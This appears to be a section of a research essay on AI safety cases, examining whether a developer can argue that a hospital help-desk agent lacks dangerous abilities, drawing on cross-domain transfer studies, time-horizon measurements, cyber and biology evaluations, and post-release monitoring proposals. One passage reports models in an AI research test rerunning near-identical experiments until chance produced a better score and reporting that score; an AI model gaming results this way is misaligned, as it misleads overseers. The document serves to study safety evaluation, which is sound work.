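Weak transfer can itself be dangerous. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes systems that plan well but understand the wider consequences poorly, and so carry out unsafe plans competently. The hospital agent may be excellent at restarting services but know little about intensive care. If it restarts a server that relays patients' heart readings, it does harm because its technical skill did not transfer to clinical judgement.

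The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes such failures as malfunctions, separately from misuse and broader effects on society, and says that its categories are not exhaustive. The hospital agent's objective covers only serious attacks, so it excludes accidents of this kind. The hospital still needs an argument about accidents, and the developer can't make that argument by showing that the agent knows little outside its trained domain.

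#### Can a developer repair premise 4?

Some developers claim to have listed every pathway to a given harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) are more careful about cyberattacks, which they divide into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, developers would test at least the easiest routes to harm. They reason that a system that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is sensible if the attacks that are easy for people are also easy for the system, but machine skills may be too uneven for that. The impostor's ticket also required no attacking skill from the agent.

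Developers cannot test for novel attacks in advance because nobody knows what they would be. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. They also describe uncertainty about completeness, such as whether anyone has identified all the relevant risks, as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

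In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined the claim that this monitoring lets a developer detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They divided the argument for the claim into seven components. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They also noticed a circularity. To judge how much a monitoring failure would matter, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks that monitoring might miss, but nobody has foreseen those attacks.

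In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute focused on the dangers of advanced AI, compares a developer's situation to crossing a minefield. The developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those it still cannot detect. MIRI finds that most companies' safety frameworks do better at the first task than at the other two.

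Outside critics can find some of the missing routes. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly asking reviewers to find flaws, to counter the developer's wish to show that its system is safe. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A reviewer at the hospital might well have thought of the impostor's ticket. But failing to find more routes is weaker evidence than a reason why no others could exist, and the hospital's developer has no such reason for network attacks. It could defend the narrower premise that one named kind of attack, by a user with stated permissions, needs a skill the agent lacks.

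### Evidence for the other premises

The developer's own records are enough to support premise 1 if it covers only post-training. If it also covers pretraining, the developer would need evidence from the base model's supplier about what the pretraining data contained.

The most direct evidence for premise 2 is a controlled comparison. The developer makes three copies of the base model, leaves one unchanged, trains one on help-desk tickets and trains the last on break-ins. The developer then scores all three on the same break-in tasks and calculates the transfer ratio.

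Evidence from nearby tasks would also help. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky described testing whether a model has learned only shallow patterns by giving it examples slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. He added that he would have liked to treat multiplying 27 by 18 and finding the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle as separate abilities, but that Codex had shown them to be close together. If the hospital agent failed on tickets only slightly unlike those it trained on, weak transfer to break-ins would be easier to believe. But the agent would also be a poor product, since a help desk gets new kinds of problems every week.

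Premise 3 depends on how hard the testers tried. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers refine prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning over several rounds until further effort brings little improvement, and that independent reviewers then examine the records. Even then, a well-resourced attacker might have better training examples than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws. One success by an outsider using the same model would show that the testers had missed something.

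To support premise 5, the developer would need a list of the changes it expects during the year, new tests after each important change, and an agreement that the hospital will not connect new tools without telling the developer. It would also need a way to detect problems and withdraw the agent quickly. These measures would not cover an intruder who had copied the weights, because the developer cannot retest or withdraw a copy that someone else controls.

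## How far training in one domain carries over to another

Researchers have run the three-copy comparison that would test premise 2, although their target domains were harmless ones such as online shopping, logic puzzles and programming exercises. Let *s* be the model's starting score in the target domain, *x* its score there after training elsewhere and *t* its score there after training in the target domain itself. Then:

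transfer ratio = (*x* − *s*) / (*t* − *s*)

A ratio of 1 means that training in another domain helped as much as training in the target domain. A ratio of 0 means the outside training made no difference, and a negative ratio means it made the model worse.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents built on Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The version with 7 billion weights scored 28.59 out of 100 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 86.50 after training there. A copy trained instead on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine, scored 47.07 on WebShop. That is a gain of 18.48 points, about 32% of the 57.91-point gain from training on WebShop itself. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the copy trained on SearchQA searched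 for the key details.

### Mathematics, code and puzzles

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and tables. They trained separate copies of the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 on each set. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other domains, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the copy had trained on the same domain.

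The researchers suspect that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen2.5 had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost anything could draw those skills out. If so, the hospital agent's developer should expect network security, which is common in public text, to respond to training in other domains more like code than like logic puzzles. But the researchers did not vary the pretraining data, and difficulty could explain some of the pattern. Easy coding and mathematics tests gained more from other domains than hard ones did, and the tests with the lowest starting scores gained almost nothing.

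On a hard mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one when each had 64 attempts and needed to succeed only once. Training had made this model succeed more reliably without extending what it could eventually solve. The trained 32-billion-weight model, however, kept its lead over the original at every number of attempts tested.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, ran a smaller comparison on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model. The first row gives its starting scores, and the others give the change after training:

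| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 |
| Mathematics | +25.00 | −3.23 | +13.35 |
| Code | −3.31 | +6.49 | +13.48 |
| Puzzles | +6.99 | +3.89 | +52.91 |

The transfer ratio from mathematics to puzzles is 13.35 / 52.91, or 0.25. From mathematics to code it is −0.50.

The code average combines scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of writing short programs, and these scores can move in opposite directions. When the model was trained on only one of the two mathematics datasets, its HumanEval score rose from 70.12 to 82.00, slightly above the 80.49 it reached by training on code, but its MBPP score fell from 64.80 to 39.20. A developer would report a transfer ratio above 1 after running only HumanEval, but would report that mathematics training had badly damaged the model's coding after running only MBPP.

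Some of this damage may come from the prompt format. In another experiment, Li, Pan and colleagues took a version of the model that already followed instructions, trained it on puzzles and tested it with different prompt templates, the fixed text wrapped around each question. It scored 73.20 on a mathematics test with the template used in training and 1.80 with another. The first score shows that the model could do the mathematics, so the second doesn't show a lack of ability. Negative transfer in a safety case therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other failed test.

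Answer format can also exaggerate positive transfer. The base model scored 0.27 on zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house. The instruction-following version scored 31.50 before any of this training. Much of the base model's apparent gain in logic may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected form. The same mathematics training raised the instruction-following version's puzzle average by only 4.93 points.

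Measured transfer to zebra puzzles also depends heavily on which puzzles are used. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested three models built from the same Qwen2.5 base, which other groups had trained on mathematics or science. All three scored 1.00 or less, which suggests no transfer from mathematics to this kind of logic. The group's own model, trained on all six domains, scored 39.40. But models that Li, Pan and colleagues trained on mathematics scored between 18 and 21 on a different set of zebra puzzles, which suggests quite a lot of transfer.

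#### Knowledge-heavy tasks

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with the versions their developers had started from. Across 16 tests, reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 2.87 points in the trained domains and lowered them by 3.19 points outside them. Models trained on mathematics or code tended to improve at both, but not at tasks that depend on knowledge of law, finance or medicine.

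Published models differ in many ways besides their training domain, so the researchers also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. No copy made a statistically significant overall gain outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost an average of 1.81 points elsewhere, improving on code but getting worse on knowledge-heavy tasks.

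The copy trained on knowledge-heavy problems improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-heavy tests. The transfer ratio is therefore misleading for transfer into that domain, because its denominator, *t* − *s*, is negative. A copy that also got worse at those tests after training in another domain would have a positive ratio, as though the training had helped. Developers should report score changes in points alongside any ratio.

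Training on varied, loosely structured problems helped models with mathematics, but not the reverse. This fits Järviniemi's suggestion that one skill can depend on another without the dependence being mutual. The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from small models and the knowledge-heavy category covers very different subjects. One model's score at checking statements against tables fell from 64.18% to 48.39% after it was trained on finance.

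*Breaking Barriers* and *Can One Domain Help Others?* disagree about whether training on mathematics improves coding. Differences between the starting models may explain this, since the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment had already learned to reason from a stronger model. Results also varied widely among three published models of different sizes that one group had trained on code by the same method. Outside coding, the 3-billion-weight model gained 2.55 points, the 7-billion-weight model lost 23.31 and the 14-billion-weight model gained 24.34. A developer who used the 7-billion-weight model's result to predict the largest model's would have been wrong by almost 48 points.

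### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Those studies tested models on questions and short programs. An agent acts repeatedly and uses the result of each action to choose the next, so training could teach it general habits that a single question would not reveal. Training could also teach it habits that work only with one set of tools.

Xi and colleagues trained agents in five text-based environments. Besides WebShop and SearchQA, they used TextCraft (making items in a game), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). Their scores for the 7-billion-weight model give these transfer ratios:

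| Trained in | Tested in WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| SearchQA | 0.32 | 1 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| TextCraft | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ALFWorld | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.27 |
| BabyAI | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Gain from training there, in points | 57.91 | 14.93 | 47.25 | 65.44 | 21.79 |

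The average of the 20 ratios between different environments is 0.12, which is weak transfer. The highest is 0.61, from SearchQA to BabyAI. This is higher than the 0.32 from SearchQA to WebShop, but the gain in points was smaller (13.33 against 18.48) because the model was already good at BabyAI and had less to gain from training there.

BabyAI training hurt the model most in WebShop, where its score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. WebShop provides no such list, and the agent struggled to produce valid actions there. An attacker's scaffold that supplied one might restore much of the lost performance. The effect also depended on the model, since the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter version's WebShop score by 13.06 points.

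Two further results limit what a developer can infer from a low ratio. First, transfer within an environment was strong: training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the 7-billion-weight model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. If the hospital agent's training included simple security repairs, weak transfer between distant environments would be little reason to expect the agent to fail at difficult repairs. Second, agents trained in one environment and then another generally did at least as well in the second as agents trained only there. Weak transfer had not made the new environment harder to learn, which matters for a contract that includes updates.

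#### What makes an environment transfer well

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found mostly negative transfer. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). One version had already been trained on examples from three of these environments. Of 18 measurements outside the training environment, 16 were below the starting score.

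ALFWorld and SciWorld look like close neighbours, since both involve finding objects and using them in the right order. But ALFWorld training lowered the SciWorld success rate from 18.0% to 10.0%, while Sokoban training lowered it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues think that two other properties matter more than resemblance:

- **State information richness** is how much information the agent has to process at each step. They estimated it from the average number of characters in the environment's descriptions, which was 1,572 in ALFWorld and 3,114 in Sokoban.
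- **Planning complexity** is how difficult it is to put together a long plan. They estimated it from the average number of steps the agent took, counting each failure as the maximum of 50. WebShop averaged 33.9 and Sokoban 44.0.

Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which scored fairly high on both, reduced performance elsewhere the least. With only four environments, many other differences between them could explain that ranking, and the researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

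They then tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to the descriptions during training. For example, an agent in a household might read that a monitor is showing a shopping page. In all six comparisons, agents trained this way did better overall in the other environments, by a relative 5.7% to 42.5%. With one starting version, the WebShop score after ALFWorld training was 23.8 with the extra text and 15.2 without it, both below the starting score of 34.4. The extra text hardly changed the gain in ALFWorld itself.

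This is a problem for a safety case, because the developer could alter transfer without changing the tasks. If the hospital's tickets began to arrive with long, cluttered system logs attached, the next round of training might transfer more than the last, even though the developer would still record it as "help-desk tickets". Transfer also depended on the starting version. Sokoban training lowered the model's WebShop score by 19.4 points from one starting version, and by 4.3 points from the version that had already practised in WebShop.

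Both agent studies include WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results can be roughly compared. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by 5.72 points in Xi and colleagues' larger model, but lowered it by 19.2 or 7.8 points in Liu and colleagues' model, depending on which version of the model training started from. The transfer ratio between two domains probably differs from agent to agent, so a developer could not rely on a ratio measured on a different agent.

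### Learning mathematics without mathematical questions

All these experiments assume that the label on the training data describes what the model is learning. That assumption can be false in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each successive piece of text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

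In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used teacher models that were strong at mathematics to train student models only on coding or science questions. The students still improved at mathematics and approached their teachers' level. Training on prompts about following instructions also passed on mathematical skill. The effect was strong mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. In separate tests with mathematics questions, problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved, which suggests that students were learning a way of reasoning more than particular answers.

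In one experiment, a student model learned from two teachers. The mathematics teacher came from a different base model. The teacher for science and instructions shared the student's base model and was also very good at mathematics. As the researchers increased the proportion of mathematics questions, the student's scores fell on all four mathematics tests, because it was learning less from the second teacher, whose mathematical skill it could absorb.

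Suppose the hospital agent's teacher had been a larger model from the same family that could break into servers. The training records would list only help-desk tickets, yet the agent might have moved closer to the teacher's skill at break-ins. Li, Kong and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, so this is possible but not demonstrated. But they warn that sending each kind of question to a different teacher "should not be treated as a strict capability or safety boundary". To support premise 1, the developer would need to disclose the teacher as well as the tickets.

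A student model may be less likely to learn facts than skills from on-policy distillation. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) uses random lookup tables as facts, which a model has to memorise because it cannot work them out. It uses chains and branching trees of lookups to test the skill of combining facts in the right order. The student learned the skill but not the facts. If this holds outside an artificial setting, a student would be more likely to pick up a general method of attack than the obscure facts needed for weapons biology. But an agent that can search the internet could look up some of those facts.

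Even within mathematics, topic can be a poor guide to how well training transfers. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) sorts problems by topic and approach into a two-by-two grid, holds out one cell and compares how well training on each of the others prepares a model for it. Sharing an approach helped more than sharing a topic. Help-desk work and network attacks are different topics, but both involve forming a guess about a system, testing it and reading the result, so training on one may carry over to the other.

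### From average gains to an upper bound

To support an inability argument, the developer needs an upper bound on one dangerous ability, but most of these studies report average gains across harmless tasks. In Xi and colleagues' 20 pairings for the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 3.44 points, but half the pairings gained more than that, and the largest gain was 18.48 points.

The largest observed gain is not a safe upper limit either. If the 20 pairings were a random sample and a developer drew one more from the same population, the chance that its gain would be the largest would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. But help-desk work and hacking are not a random pairing. They share tools and methods, so transfer between them is likely to be towards the high end.

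A rise from 0% to 1% in the success rate of break-ins could be enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts, but it would barely affect an average. The studies were designed to measure whether training makes models generally better or worse, and most of their tests are too coarse to rule out a change this small.

The models were also small by commercial standards, with at most 32 billion weights. Some training runs were short. Cheng, Hao and colleagues used 3,000 problems per domain, and Liu and colleagues usually stopped after 150 training steps. It is unclear which way the small models and short runs bias the results. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the trained domain grew during training and then levelled off, and that larger models did not generalise better on average. But their sample includes the 14-billion-weight model that gained almost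 as much outside its domain as inside.

The studies partly support the hospital's developer. Many pairings show little or no gain, so it would be wrong to assume that training an agent in one domain makes it much better at everything. But the studies don't establish that transfer is generally weak. Whether training in one domain helped or hurt performance in another depended on model size, starting version and prompt format, so the developer would have to measure transfer to break-ins in its own agent.

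### Time horizons across domains

A developer without such measurements might try to use an agent's software score as a guide to what it can do in other domains. The best-known software score is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons across nine benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics competitions and science questions ranged from about 50 minutes to 200 or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

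These figures compare performance across domains but don't measure transfer, because METR did not train models in one domain and test them in another. They still help estimate how long an inability claim is likely to hold. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the weaker domain would reach the level where the stronger one started in just under two years. METR also noted that poor tools might explain part of the gap in computer use. In one of the two benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. A better interface could close that kind of gap quickly.

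Models had longer horizons in some other domains than in software, which lay in the middle of the group that included mathematics and science questions. The comparison left out most of the skills used in nursing and management, and METR listed benchmarks of dangerous capabilities among the experiments it might run later.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated through the spring of 2026, says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will probably "range over several orders of magnitude". It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. Even within software, success varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results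 on the rest. A developer whose proxy task came from the third it always failed would have learned little about its performance on the others.

Ratios between horizons are also hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same pattern held for attacks, an agent with a 3-minute horizon would be much closer to managing half-hour attacks than one would expect from the tenfold gap.

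METR released a new assessment in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker on work that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

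Weak transfer gives a developer some reason to doubt that high software scores imply equally good judgement elsewhere. It gives less reason to doubt a model's skill at network attacks. A computer can check automatically whether a break-in worked, much as it can check whether a program runs, and models have been improving fastest at this kind of work.

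## Dangerous abilities that appeared without targeted training, and some that did not

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the general public, largely because it was so good at attacking software, a skill the company said it had not explicitly trained. The hospital agent's developer, by contrast, argues that its agent can't attack networks because it was never trained to.

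Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It imposed this restriction because of what the model did in testing, although its safety policy did not require it.

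### The jump from one model to the next

Anthropic's previous best model was Claude Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues tested both models at Anthropic on two new academic benchmarks. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to take unauthorised control of a program using a known flaw that has since been repaired in the real software. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and leaves the browser's defences for V8 switched on. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds an independent test on a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

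| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: successes with the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym: successes with any flaw | 36 | 226 |
| ExploitBench: flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| AISI network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI network: complete takeovers in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

The zero on ExploitBench may partly reflect the scaffold. Only Mythos Preview gained full control on the benchmark's standard scaffold, but one other model did so for two of the 41 flaws with a proprietary scaffold. A developer who had tested that model only on the standard scaffold would have wrongly reported that it could not gain full control.

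AISI also tested the models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the simulated network, it was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended networks.

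Mythos Preview failed one of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment called Cooling Tower. AISI warned against reading this as weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger one that partners received in April, and AISI later reported that the April version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An inability claim that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have left unclear which version it covered.

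Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also checked whether the jump was as large as Anthropic suggested. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a large jump, but even on the old trend a model this capable would have arrived around November 2026, so anyone who wrote a one-year safety case in January 2026 should have expected leading models to reach this level within the year.

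Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

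Models were already good at finding flaws, which is close to ordinary debugging, before they became good at exploiting them, which is a more specialised skill. One would expect this order if skill were spreading outwards from programming, but also if exploitation were just harder.

### How much of the jump was transfer

Exploiting a flaw starts with the same skills as repairing one, so the Mythos Preview case is good evidence that ability can spread between neighbouring domains, but weak evidence about distant ones. It gives the hospital agent's developer much more reason to worry about network attacks than about weapons biology.

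The case doesn't provide a transfer ratio because Anthropic has not published a comparison between copies of one model, some trained on code and some not. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 may differ in size, pretraining data and post-training. Some of the gain may also have come from better use of the many accounts of attacks in ordinary internet text, rather than from the tasks Anthropic chose for post-training.

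Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's disclosures how much security work was in the training data. The company describes the data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but gives no breakdown by subject. "Not explicitly trained" could be true even if the coding tasks included thousands of security repairs, or if some synthetic data came from a model with substantial knowledge of attacks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, restates Anthropic's wording as the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Reviewers should notice the difference, because only the weaker claim is compatible with extensive security work in the training data.

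Wherever the ability came from, the fact that the developer had not deliberately trained for it would have been weak evidence in a safety case that Mythos Preview would fail. If general training produced the ability, leaving attacks out of the training tasks did not prevent it. The ability may instead have come from security material mixed into the rest of the training data, in which case a developer's account of what it deliberately trained on reveals little about what the model learned.

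A similar case followed three months later, which makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July, states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them "likely comes from general improvements". In 410 attempts at the ExploitBench flaws, Opus 5 gained full control 99 times, compared with twice for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 132 times for Mythos 5, Anthropic's specialist-access model. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits in 250 attempts, up from 22 for Opus 4.8.

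Other attack skills improved less. On a benchmark of multi-stage operations against networks with simulated staff and defences, Opus 5 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws in open-source programs, but produced only 4 complete exploits for them, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Cybersecurity is therefore too broad a domain to describe with one transfer figure. A developer who extrapolated from the small improvement in multi-stage operations would have badly underestimated the improvement in writing browser exploits.

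### Biology and the missing specialist

Anthropic's judgements on biological and chemical weapons have moved more slowly. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

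Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in September. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had written that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it errs on the side of assuming so. It placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology and chemistry tests, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had made that earlier judgement "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. On cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every test that Anthropic reported.

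General ability and attack skills rose together, but the ability to replace a weapons specialist did not follow. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 suggest an explanation other than the weak transfer that a developer would want to cite. The model had biological knowledge and could apply it to a well-defined problem. It scored 0.59 on virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. On a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences from a small dataset, its average performance beat at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had tried it.

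Opus 5 struggled to manage a long project. Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. In one run, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic found that it repeatedly got stuck checking its own work.

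Three runs are limited evidence, and Anthropic did not test the finished Opus 5 in this way. Still, getting lost in one's own checks is not a weakness in biology. If this weakness is what keeps a model below CB-2, better training in managing long software projects might fix it, and the model could then cross the threshold without new biology training. The judgement also doesn't cleanly measure transfer, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much biology its models practise after pretraining.

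#### A trial with people in a laboratory

Physical work is another obstacle. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks represented a core sequence of steps in virology, which 5.2% of the AI group completed, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was well within chance.

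This trial measured what people achieved with a model's help, so the result depends on much more than the model's knowledge. A novice has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out delicate work by hand. Even a model that could give the whole procedure correctly might make little difference. The result therefore shows that novices did not readily gain practical skill from the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model's own skills failed to transfer to biology.

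The trial also doesn't rule out a useful amount of help. Each group had about 76 people, and so few completed the sequence that the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI assistance more than tripled the completion rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. A developer could use the trial to argue that beginners with the mid-2025 models it tested were unlikely to become competent virologists in a few weeks, but that argument doesn't extend to trained biologists or to the models of late 2026.

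### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, reports a test in which models were not strong at AI research, even though it is close to programming and companies are deliberately building models to do it. This suggests that closeness to a trained domain is not enough for strong performance.

Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. For comparison, the researchers used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen SDPO.

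Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar running times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported that score.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 could not match the original result even when the researchers gave it the paper. So besides being short of ideas, the models had trouble carrying out one that others had already shown to work.

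The models had a great deal of practice at the programming involved, so it would be odd to call this weak transfer. Feedback is one likely difference from exploiting software. A model can find out in seconds whether an attack on a program works, but a small improvement in training takes hours of computing to measure and can be hard to distinguish from random variation. However, Owen and Bye tested only one invention and did not vary the quality of feedback to see whether it mattered.

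A model that fails to do a whole research project alone can still be very useful to researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Epoch AI measured what a model could invent by itself, while METR estimated what people and models achieve together. A safety case that relied on the 15% figure would provide almost no evidence about what they achieve together, just as a test in which the hospital agent attacks a network alone provides little evidence about an attack in which a person directs it.

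### Predicting the next model's abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in ability long before Mythos Preview. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models did little better than guessing across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at larger sizes.

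Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the tests' scoring methods. If a test requires an exact answer, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero. When they gave partial credit, the same models usually improved smoothly.

A simple model of an attack reproduces the effect. If an attack has *n* steps and a model completes each independently with probability *q*, it completes the whole attack with probability *q*^*n*. With 32 steps, raising *q* from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of complete success from 0.08% to about 19%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump to someone who counts only completed attacks.

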